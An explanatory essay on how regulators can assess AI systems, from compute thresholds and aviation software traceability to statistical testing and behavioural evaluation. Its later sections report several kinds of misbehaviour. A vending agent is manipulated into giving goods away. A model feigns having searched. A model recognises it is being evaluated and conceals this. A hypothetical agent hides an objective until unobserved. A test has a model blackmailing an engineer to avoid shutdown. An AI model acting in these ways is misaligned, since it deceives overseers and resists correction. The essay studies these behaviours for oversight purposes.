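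*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which makes the best argument for such thresholds, recommends using them only as a filter to pick out models that might be risky. Developers would then have to notify the authorities and evaluate those models, while regulators would update the thresholds over time and add other measures. Even as a filter, a fixed threshold may eventually catch many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

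The opposite problem, that some highly capable models stay below the compute threshold, has become more serious. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced stronger models. Developers now also rely on synthetic data, reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, and *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Epoch AI says that regulatory frameworks often don't count the compute used for these methods.

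Better counting would solve only part of the problem, because developers need fewer operations each year to get the same performance. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years, which is below even the European threshold.

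In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's law does not define those as frontier models. The law's company-wide duties would still apply to Anthropic if it had trained any model above that threshold, but the duties for individual frontier models would not cover some of the company's most capable models.

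Kaplan was replying to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the industry should agree on a limit for *pre-training loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training (lower is better). The Chinese technology site's report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

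| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on pre-training loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked the more capable o3. Most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 must come from what happened after pre-training, mainly reinforcement learning. A regulator who looks only at pre-training will misjudge a model's ability, whether they measure loss or compute.

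Anthropic has an interest in which limits apply to it, and Kaplan was arguing against a rival's proposal. Still, it's hard to see how a limit set at a fixed number of operations could remain appropriate as these changes continue. Kaplan prefers several measures, including capability benchmarks taken after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the company. The benchmarks, however, again give only a lower bound on what a model can do. A regulator has to choose between a number that is easy to define but only loosely related to capability and one that is more closely related but hard to determine precisely.

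Compute isn't easy for outsiders to check, either. In March 2025, Anthropic corrected a published estimate, explaining that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not reach 10²⁶ operations (Willison, 2025). Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Applying the threshold therefore depends on what the developer declares. The open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute and test results.

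### The shopkeeping agent

Project Vend, Anthropic's vending-machine trial, is a good test of declarations because the job was modest. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the company asked the agent to stock things employees would want, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. Selling snacks isn't among the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, so the Act would not have required the file it requires for high-risk systems.

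A list of the agent's abilities would have looked good, because it noticed demand for specialty drinks, found suitable products and adjusted its stock to what employees liked. But it also gave steep discounts when customers asked, and failed to notice that they were exploiting its prices. At one point it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

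Before the trial, an inspector could have used the declared purpose to judge the result, because a shop that is supposed to make a profit has failed if it loses money. The inspector could have learned more about what could go wrong from a list of the agent's permissions. An agent that sets prices can sell below cost, and one that can message staff can mislead them. Its budget would also have roughly limited the losses. The list would not have included the blazer, because nobody would have anticipated it.

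By contrast, a tester who pretended to be a customer and haggled could probably have discovered the agent's weakness for giving discounts in an afternoon. After the first month, Anthropic had seen it happen repeatedly and could fairly have declared that the agent "gives goods away when customers press it". The improved version of December 2025 did so much better in the company's offices that a provider might reasonably have deleted that warning, but the same version gave away a games console at the *Wall Street Journal*.

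According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the agent in both phases did some tasks competently, failed unpredictably at others and was easy to manipulate. Its particular failures were unpredictable, and no declaration would have mentioned live fish. But the old warning about customers who press for favours would have been more useful to the newspaper than the new results were. The newspaper would have needed to know that the good results came from a shop whose customers worked for Anthropic, which built the agent. Two offices are a small sample, though, and reporters may have tried harder than Anthropic's staff to trick the agent.

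## Tracing each function to a part of the system: the aviation model and where it breaks

A company that writes flight software for airliners has to show which code carries out each function, not just declare what the software does, and it has to account for any code that serves no function. This is the strictest form of functional mapping, and aviation regulators are now deciding what to ask for when part of the software is a neural network.

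### Links in both directions

The main standard is DO-178C, published in 2011. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept it as a way to show that airborne software is safe. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, down to E.

Thrust reversers slow a landing jet by redirecting engine thrust forwards. A system requirement might be that they open only on the ground. Engineers refine this into a high-level software requirement about what the program must check, then into a low-level requirement that names the sensors and the logic, and finally into code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that at Level A, links must run through all four layers in both directions. An inspector can trace a requirement down to the code and the tests, or a line of code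 up to the reason it exists. Code with no requirement behind it is *extraneous* and counts as a finding against the developer, even if it works correctly.

The demands are lower for lower-risk software. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) states that developers of Level D software may only have to provide assurance for the high-level requirements, while Level C and above need it for every layer.

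### Four tests for three conditions

Testers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised, a measure called *structural coverage*. According to a research report for the FAA, structural coverage shows how complete the tests are and helps show that the software has no unintended functions.

The most critical software has to meet a demanding version called *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, define it as showing, by running the program, that each condition in a decision independently affects the outcome. Suppose the reversers open only if

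A and (B or C)

where A means that the pilot has pulled the lever, B that a sensor detects weight on the landing gear, and C that the wheels are spinning. Four tests are enough:

| Test | A: lever pulled | B: weight on gear | C: wheels spinning | Reversers open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever and have different outcomes, so the lever affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the weight sensor, and tests 3 and 4 for the wheels. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of the "or" in the requirement, tests 1 and 4 would fail.

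Three yes-or-no conditions have 2³ = 8 combinations, and ten independent conditions have 1,024. NASA's software handbook recommends MC/DC where running every combination is impractical. For ten conditions, MC/DC may need only 11 tests. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

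For a regulator, the most valuable feature is that coverage measurement exposes code nobody asked for. Suppose a programmer left in a maintenance switch, D, that opens the reversers regardless of the other conditions. The requirements don't mention D, so the testers leave it off and all four tests pass. But the coverage measurement shows that no test has shown D changing the result, and someone has to explain why. The NASA handbook gives four possible explanations for uncovered code, each of which requires action: a missing requirement, a missing test, useless code, or code that belongs to another configuration.

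MC/DC doesn't check whether the requirement is right. If the reversers should wait for both sensors, the software will pass all four tests and still be dangerous.

### Why a neural network gets full marks

A simple neural network consists of layers, each of which does a calculation like this:

output = max(0, W × input + b)

W is a table of weights, b is a list of further numbers, and max(0, …) replaces negative results with zero. The program runs almost the same multiplications and additions for every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for helicopter and avionics makers, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons (the network's basic units) to some degree. A single test can therefore give 100% coverage.

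The earlier loan formula has the same problem on a small scale. If the weight on the credit score changes from 0.01 to −0.01, the bank will favour the worst borrowers, but the program still runs the same line. A sensible test would catch such a large error, but the inspector loses the warning that the tests are incomplete. The forgotten maintenance switch showed up as code that no test had run, while an unwanted behaviour in a network is spread across weights that take part in every calculation. Counting neurons instead of lines doesn't solve this, because studies reported by Luettig and colleagues have found that it doesn't cover behaviour in the same way.

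The links between layers break as well. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned aviation standard, SAE International and EUROCAE say that the low-level design a machine develops is "not directly traceable to functional needs". Zietsman attributes much of the problem to AI systems being non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. That is often true of chatbots, which usually choose their words partly at random, but it is a poor explanation for aviation, where the networks now under consideration are frozen before use. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that such a network responds consistently to similar inputs. It can be as repeatable as the reverser code even though no person chose any particular weight.

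### What EASA asks for instead

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that it may be hard to describe a learned system's behaviour fully through "flow-down of requirements", the step-by-step refinement that DO-178C relies on. EASA's replacement is *learning assurance*, which requires developers to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the trained component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. They must also show that the component *generalises*, meaning that it works on new data, and is *robust*, meaning that small disturbances don't disrupt it.

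EASA set this out in the second issue of its AI concept paper in March 2024, where one of the worked examples is a camera system that guides a landing aircraft. Using the requirements that Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise, the developer of such a system would:

- declare its operating domain, such as the distances, weather and types of runway it is meant for;
- show that the training and test images suit that domain, without critical gaps;
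- measure performance on images kept apart from training, and put a number on how far performance could fall on new ones;
- check that the network still behaves the same way after it moves from the training computers to the aircraft's own;
- keep records that trace each version of the network back through its training runs to the raw data.

Where nobody can fully see how the network reaches its results, EASA expects additional safety measures.

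Luettig and colleagues tried the process on a small system of their own. Their network measures how voltage changes with current to identify the device plugged into an aircraft computer. They tested it with coloured LED lamps. Mistaking the colour of a cabin light hardly matters, but if the network mistakes some other device for a lamp, the computer could send that device the wrong current and start a fire.

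They could follow the process and meet key objectives, but they had no reliable way to show that the data covered the whole operating domain, and the guidance didn't tell them how much data would be enough. Many objectives also assumed that the system advises people, which theirs doesn't. The number of objectives barely changed between Level A and Level D, so a company could reasonably object to doing almost as much work for cabin lights as for emergency lights.

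None of this is settled law. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that they cover supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, with generative AI to follow. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, hand-built symbolic AI and operations that may have no person present.

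The joint industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming for June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft due on 31 December.

The FAA has worked case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how it agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence for a small Level D neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The FAA also worries that ED-324 concentrates on how developers work and pays too little attention to the finished model. It wants requirements on measurable properties of the model itself, such as its expected error and how much its output shifts when an input changes slightly.

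### Different models, same test score

Suppose the painted markings and the edge lights appear together in every photograph used to train and test two runway-detection networks. One network learns to detect runways by their markings and the other by their lights. Both find 98% of the runways in the test photographs. But the first fails when snow covers the markings, and the second fails when a power cut puts out the lights.

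Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem *underspecification* in 2020. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test data but behave differently in use. The developer may have changed only the random numbers that training starts from.

Under DO-178C, an engineer would have had to write a low-level requirement saying whether the software should use the markings, the lights or both. Luettig and colleagues say that in machine learning the data take the place of low-level requirements, and here the data didn't specify which to use. Photographs of snow and power cuts would close this particular gap, which is why EASA puts so much weight on checking data against the operating domain. But someone has to think of those conditions before the data can be checked for them.

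Models can also disagree without any change in conditions. *Predictive multiplicity* means that models with similar overall accuracy give different answers about the same person. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose that providers measure it. A provider would train many models, keep those whose accuracy is close to the best one, and calculate a *conflict ratio* for each person:

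conflict ratio = number of models in the minority ÷ number of models kept

If 60 out of 100 hiring models would invite an applicant to an interview and 40 would not, the ratio is 0.4. The highest possible value is 0.5, when the models split evenly.

Frohnapfel and colleagues tested several ways of finding conflicts, using American survey data to predict from 13 features whether a person has a job. For each method they trained 253 decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. Training every tree on the same 7,000 people missed many of the conflicts. Varying the training data revealed more, and drawing random samples from the same 7,000 people worked about as well as collecting new data for every tree.

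They also used records of American defendants from research on COMPAS, a score that estimates the risk of reoffending. With 500 trees, about 48% of the people received a different prediction from at least one tree. With a full count of more than two million simple trees, the share rose to 52%.

Those percentages are less alarming than they sound, because a person counts as conflicted if just one tree among two million disagrees with the rest. In the survey experiment, "similar accuracy" also allowed a gap of 10 percentage points. The best tree was right about 78% of the time, so one that was right 68% of the time still qualified, and few employers would regard the two as interchangeable. The results do show that overall accuracy doesn't always determine individual decisions, but a regulator can't use them to estimate how many people would be affected among the models a careful provider would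 seriously consider.

The AI Act requires the technical file to give accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues see conflict ratios as one way to meet the requirement for specific persons, but a provider could argue that figures for groups, such as older applicants, are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues also advise employers to send high-conflict cases to a person, which they acknowledge goes beyond what the law requires.

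These conflicts arise even with a small decision tree that anyone can read from top to bottom, so opacity isn't their cause. An inspector could follow a rejected applicant's path through the tree and see which question decided the case, but couldn't find a requirement that explains why the provider used this tree rather than one that would have invited the applicant. DO-178C requires links in two directions, and a readable learned model restores only the link from the decision to the part that produced it.

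### A map that stops at the edge of the model

Under learning assurance, engineers still assign a function to the learned component, which the draft ED-324 treats as a single bounded unit, and they trace the ordinary code around it as before. Inside the unit, they instead trace requirements to data and test results, and each version of the model to its training. An inspector can find out which images of snow were used to train the network and how often it fails in snow, but not which part of the network deals with snow.

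A functional map is evidence of how a system is built, while learning assurance is evidence of how developers trained a model and how well it performed. Luettig and colleagues similarly say that a gap remains between the specified requirements and what the model actually does. The biggest loss without a functional map is the check for extraneous code. EASA lists the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the challenges its guidance must address, but without a map developers can look for such behaviour only by testing, unless interpretability research finds a way to read it from the weights.

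A defender of learning assurance could reply that DO-178C never proved software safe either, since software can comply with it and still implement a wrong requirement. Aviation also accepts statistical requirements elsewhere. Luettig and colleagues give the example of satellite navigation, which for some flights has to be accurate to within 0.124 nautical miles (about 230 metres) 95% of the time. This is a fair answer to anyone who insists on a complete map. But engineers have mathematical models for some navigation errors, which depend on equipment and satellite positions. Nobody has a comparable model of how a network will err on an unfamiliar image.

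The regulators' limits suggest that they don't yet consider the two kinds of evidence equal. EASA will at first accept learned components only at Level C or below, and the first version of ED-324 will have the same limit. Both exclude models that continue learning in service. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the pilots' association ECA rejects the idea that the label "AI" makes a lower level of control or understanding necessary.

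Developers can restore some traceability by putting ordinary code around the network. If a network recommends cruising altitudes, a few traceable lines can block any altitude above the aircraft's ceiling, regardless of what the network has learned. This works when a simple rule can identify a dangerous answer. It wouldn't catch an altitude that is permitted but wastes fuel, and no short rule could detect that a CV-screening tool had rejected the wrong applicant. Developers can't rely on the network's own confidence to catch these errors either, because it can be unreliable on unfamiliar data, as Luettig and colleagues warn.

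### Models without an operating domain

Learning assurance depends on being able to describe the conditions in which the system will operate. A developer might describe runway approaches by distance, height, visibility, time of day and crosswind. Dividing each into ten steps gives 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations, which is too many to test in flight but few enough to sample or simulate. Luettig and colleagues caution that automatic methods for finding extreme cases work only with a limited number of dimensions. For a chatbot, nobody has even a rough list of the dimensions that would cover everything people might type.

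The aviation uses EASA is considering are mostly narrow. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists tasks such as spotting debris on a runway and avoiding other aircraft, and puts large language models in a mixed category that still needs guidance. But a general-purpose model can be used for a narrow task. For example, the programme for an EASA event in August 2025 includes a joint study with the Lufthansa Group of a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model (EASA, 2025).

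The developer of such an assistant could declare a domain, such as fault reports on one type of aircraft, and test the assistant on past faults. But a developer that had licensed the model from another company and never seen the training data would struggle to provide evidence about training. EASA says that a learned model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". By that standard, a developer that licenses a language model lacks much of the evidence, however carefully it tests the model.

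EASA makes an exception for tools that aviation organisations use in their own work, which may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify their output. A mechanic who checks every suggested repair against the manual could therefore use an assistant whose functions nobody can trace. A mechanic who usually accepts suggestions without checking them would not meet this condition, and EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

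The maker of a CV-screening tool is in much the same position as the maker of the troubleshooting assistant. It can name the jobs, languages and countries the tool is meant for and test it on suitable CVs, but it can't trace the language model's training. Retraining the model many times to look for conflicting decisions would be far too expensive, but the maker could compare different prompts.

Zietsman suggests applying the aviation rules to the written instructions in the prompt instead, because a prompt is a fixed document that someone can check line by line. He is promoting his own framework for grading prompts, but the idea has some merit. If the prompt tells the model to ignore age, the provider could link that line to a test with pairs of CVs that differ only in graduation year. The inspector would then know that someone had tested the instruction and how well the model had followed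 it. But if the model also marks down applicants who mention a trade union, and no line of the prompt deals with unions, the inspector would miss the problem even if every link in the file were in order.

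## What testing can show when no functional map exists

The maker of the CV tool could accept that nobody can map a neural network, but reply that an inspector never needed links between functions and parts. Researchers still debate how lithium prevents episodes of mania, but doctors may prescribe it because patients in trials did better with it than without it. If a medicine can reach the market on evidence of its effects alone, it seems unfair to ask more of a program that ranks job applicants. This is a serious objection to the case against the three instruments, because showing that a network can't be mapped doesn't answer it.

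### Testing in place of a map

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) also make the comparison with medicines in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. They wrote while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, and complained that the draft demanded a huge volume of documents but set no testable level of quality. In their view, a trustworthy AI system differs from a carelessly made one only in how precisely its makers defined where it would be used, and in whether they tested it statistically there. Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells a certificate based on such testing, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

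Nessler and colleagues give the example of a knife whose maker trained it on apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. The knife fails on one variety of apple, squashes bent cucumbers and is nearly useless outside the kitchen. A buyer would learn none of this from the declared purpose, "cutting vegetables". Nessler and colleagues would ask for the probability that the knife fails to cut a vegetable while someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. The figure would probably be different for a commercial kitchen.

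To get such a figure, a provider has to define the domain precisely enough for someone else to draw random cases from it, set minimum performance levels based on the risks, and test the finished system on fresh random cases. Nobody can write a formula for all possible CVs, so the provider defines the domain with a procedure for collecting one case at a time. For the CV tool, this might mean picking a random vacancy from the employers who license the tool, then a random applicant for that vacancy. A medical definition would cover the specification of the X-ray machine and how staff position the patients.

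The test cases have to be new because the result is invalid if any information about them reaches the training process, even through the engineers' memories. A fixed official test set would lose its value once developers knew what was in it.

Nessler and colleagues also oppose rules about training data, so they disagree with EASA. They argue that a representative training set guarantees nothing about the trained model, so only tests on the model can show whether it discriminates. That is a good argument about discrimination, but EASA's data checks also guard against gaps in rare conditions such as snow, which a random sample of landings may hardly include. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw extra cases from critical conditions if they correct mathematically for the oversampling.

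### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and testers try n independent cases. The chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. After 100 operations without one, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

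For a product with a million uses a day, the rule gives these limits:

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

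Testing sets looser limits on the failure rate for small groups. If 5% of the 3,000 applicants in a test of the CV tool are over 60, the test covers only 150 people in that group, and even if it finds no failures among them, the group's failure rate could still be as high as 2%. The AI Act requires accuracy figures for specific groups, so an inspector should check the size of the smallest group before relying on the total.

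Medicines have the same problem. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, notes that a reaction nobody saw in a study of 1,000 people may affect up to 0.3% of later users. The biostatistics blog post *rule of three* (2008) explains that companies choose the size of a trial to show that the medicine works, which leaves rare harms to monitoring after it goes on sale.

### Why testing can't establish very low rates

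Engineers of critical software met this limit decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance over 30 years of at least one such failure from just one of the many critical systems on board.

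They then work out what a period of perfect operation can show. If software has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of a thousand more. For an even chance of 10⁹ more, the observer would have to watch for 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

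Testing many copies at once still takes too long to measure very low failure probabilities. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, testers would wait more than a million years for one failure on one unit, and 114 years on 10,000 units. Testing can be much faster if the system rarely receives an input in service and each test is short. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the million-year wait on one unit falls to about 16 months.

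Knowledge from outside the test can make up for some of the missing hours of testing. In car crash tests, for example, physics provides a smooth link between tested and untested cases. Littlewood and Strigini say that software normally has no such link, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. A good record with earlier products doesn't help much either. If ten out of ten products built with some method met their targets, an observer who started with no other knowledge should put the chance that the next one will meet its target at 11/12, or about 92%.

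In some ways a language model is closer to Butler and Finelli's exception than to a flight computer, since a developer can collect answers from many copies at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their own paper after about 20 years and denied that it had set any fixed numerical limit. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but that the doubt was then about the test set-up and how to decide which results count as failures. Few developers could have people read three million chatbot answers, so another model usually has to grade them. If the grader misses half the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n answers with no recorded failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The developer needs a separate study to find out how many failures the grader misses.

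Testers can also learn more from each question by estimating how likely it is to produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether one answer was harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Many questions that a model nearly always refuses still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The highest of these chances rises in a regular way as the number of questions grows, so testers can extrapolate to larger sets. The researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

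A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a regulator would learn more from such a forecast than from "no failures in 900 tests". The forecast also supplies part of the theory Stanovsky and colleagues asked for, which would connect tested cases with untested ones. But the theory only covers questions of the same kind as those tested. Another language model wrote all of those, and real users may ask different ones.

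### A classifier, a chatbot and an agent

Testers can infer how a system will behave in future use from its test record only if they can recognise a failure, the test cases resemble those in use, and the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

A program that marks fractures on X-rays comes close to meeting all of them. A panel of radiologists can usually agree on whether there is a fracture, and follow-up scans settle many of the doubtful cases. Testers can draw random images from hospitals with the machines and patients that the provider has declared. A frozen network performs the same calculation on an image wherever it comes from. The program will miss some fractures, but testers can measure how often, with a margin of error. That rate applies to those hospitals and may not hold if they start using a new machine.

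With a chatbot, some failures are easy to recognise, such as a wrong dose for a common medicine. Others, such as flattering a user into a bad decision, depend on who is judging. Representative test cases are also hard to choose because users decide what to type and can try again. Nessler and colleagues think that testers can measure how an assistant responds to typical first prompts, but that it is nearly impossible to predict what a user will find by deliberately searching for a particular output. Random samples of ordinary prompts don't help with that prediction.

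For ordinary use, the best evidence comes from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They took conversations that users had with an older model, had the newer model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release they measured the same misbehaviour in real use, and the forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

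The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which they may be able to fix. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But it beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, and a regulator would most want to know about those categories.

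A regulator can take two practical points from this work. First, outsiders could make similar forecasts, because those based on a public collection of older conversations were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's private data. Second, a failure rate applies only to the kind of traffic it was measured on, and the study left out customers who reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface, as the maker of a CV tool might. A single figure in a technical file would also hide changes over time, because misbehaviour rates often varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during that time.

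The remaining requirement, that testing should not affect behaviour, is no longer safe to assume. In the system card published with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic states that the model recognises at significant rates that it is being evaluated, and doesn't always say so. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the 3/n rule still gives a correct limit, but only for behaviour under test. More tests of the same kind would tighten the limit without making it apply to ordinary use.

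Agents are harder to test than systems that give single replies. Some of their failures are obvious, such as a payment to the wrong account, but a bad outcome may also result from a hundred steps that each looked reasonable. Each test must cover a whole job, so it costs more. Jobs may not be independent either. Once customers of Anthropic's vending machine had learned that it gave discounts to people who pressed for them, they could press again, so 3,000 sales in one office would have provided far less evidence than 3,000 independent tests.

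The agent's surroundings also make testing difficult. Williams and colleagues explain that an agent may call its tools hundreds of times in one job, reading and changing files or services outside the conversation. Rebuilding those files and services exactly may be impossible in practice, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Their partial answer was to use a second model to simulate the tools. They tested this on sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used a coding agent, giving the second model a copy of the code from the time and records of past tool use. When a judging model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is encouraging for coding, where testers can restore an old copy of the files. It is less so for a recruitment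 agent, because testers can't restore the applicants who answer its emails to an earlier state.

Agents that learn while in use are also a problem for testing. Nessler and colleagues designed their method mainly for "locked" systems, which stay the same after testing, and say that no test can establish in advance how a self-optimising system will develop. In 2023 they wrote that nobody was seriously considering releasing such a system. An agent that remembers recruiters' corrections falls somewhere between locked and fully self-optimising.

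### Bounded claims and absence claims

A *bounded claim* sets an upper limit on how often a defined failure happens in defined conditions, for example: "Changing only the graduation year alters the ranking in fewer than 1 in 1,000 applications to our customers." An inspector could refute this claim with a random sample. An *absence claim* is a claim that a system does not have a particular hidden property, such as an undisclosed objective, under any conditions.

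Tests suit the first kind but can fail completely for the second. If one agent has no hidden objective, and another has one but acts on it only when it is confident that nobody is checking, both will pass every behavioural test that the second agent recognises. Acceptable and unacceptable systems then pass at the same rate, so a pass doesn't change the inspector's odds that a system is acceptable. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make the same distinction, accepting behavioural tests for measurable bias but rejecting them for hidden objectives.

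Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governable Individuals* that an operator who has seen months of good behaviour from a deployed learning robot still can't prove that the robot's effective authority hasn't widened somewhere unobserved.

An experiment at Anthropic shows that a good test score can mislead even without deception by the model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar stories in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits covering other situations.

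The researchers also trained a model on conversations in which a *user* faces the dilemma and asks for advice. With much less text, it improved as much on the original test as the model trained on their largest set of test-like examples, and it also did best on the audits. An inspector who saw only the original test could not have told the two models apart.

This is a milder form of the leak that Nessler and colleagues warned about. The developers had not trained on the test questions, but the stories were so similar that the low rate was evidence only about that type of story. Kutasov and colleagues write that a later model's score of 0% reflects their current tests and doesn't guarantee safety in all situations. A test result is much more useful to a regulator if the provider also states whether it trained on similar cases, and more useful still if the regulator has kept some tests secret.

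Providers can sometimes replace a claim that a system lacks some behaviour with a narrower claim that an inspector can check. For example, a company could report the graduation-year figure for its CV tool instead of declaring that the tool "does not discriminate".

### How far the comparison with medicines goes

Medicines show that a regulator can rely on bounded claims without a map of the mechanism, at least when the product has a stated use. A regulator approves a medicine for particular illnesses, doses and patients, which is much more like the declaration for the X-ray program than anything a chatbot's maker could write.

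Drug trials also use chance differently from the testing that Nessler and colleagues want. A trial assigns patients at random to the medicine or a comparison treatment, so that any difference in health between the groups must come from the treatment or from luck. Nessler and colleagues want test cases selected at random from the conditions of use. Few drug trials select their patients this way. Volunteers are often younger and healthier than later patients, and doctors apply the results to other people because human bodies work in broadly similar ways and every tablet contains the same substance.

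Medicine therefore has a rough theory that links tested cases to untested ones, even when nobody knows how a particular drug works. Stanovsky and colleagues argue that learned systems lack such a theory. Testers can still estimate how often a frozen classifier fails in actual use if they can draw random cases from that use. They need a theory when conditions differ from those they sampled, and general-purpose models are constantly used in new conditions.

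AI testers could use a comparison group. If a CV-screening tool wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants, an inspector can't judge that figure without knowing what share the employer's own recruiters wrongly reject. A trial could randomly assign vacancies to the tool or to recruiters and compare the results.

Other differences are harder to remove. Some chatbot users deliberately look for ways to make a model do something its provider forbids. Some people misuse painkillers, but most patients don't try anything similar with their medicine. Patients may feel better simply because they are in a trial, so researchers often don't tell them whether they are taking the real medicine. The medicine can't respond to being in a trial, whereas some models can recognise a test. A medicine's formula also normally stays the same after approval, while providers update their models.

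Because trials have limits, medical regulators continue to monitor medicines after they go on sale. This works best when harm is visible. A patient who develops a rash can see a doctor, who may suspect the new medicine and report it. An applicant whom a CV tool wrongly ranks near the bottom usually receives the same rejection as other unsuccessful applicants, and so sees no sign of an error to report.

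## Can evidence from inside a model restore the missing map?

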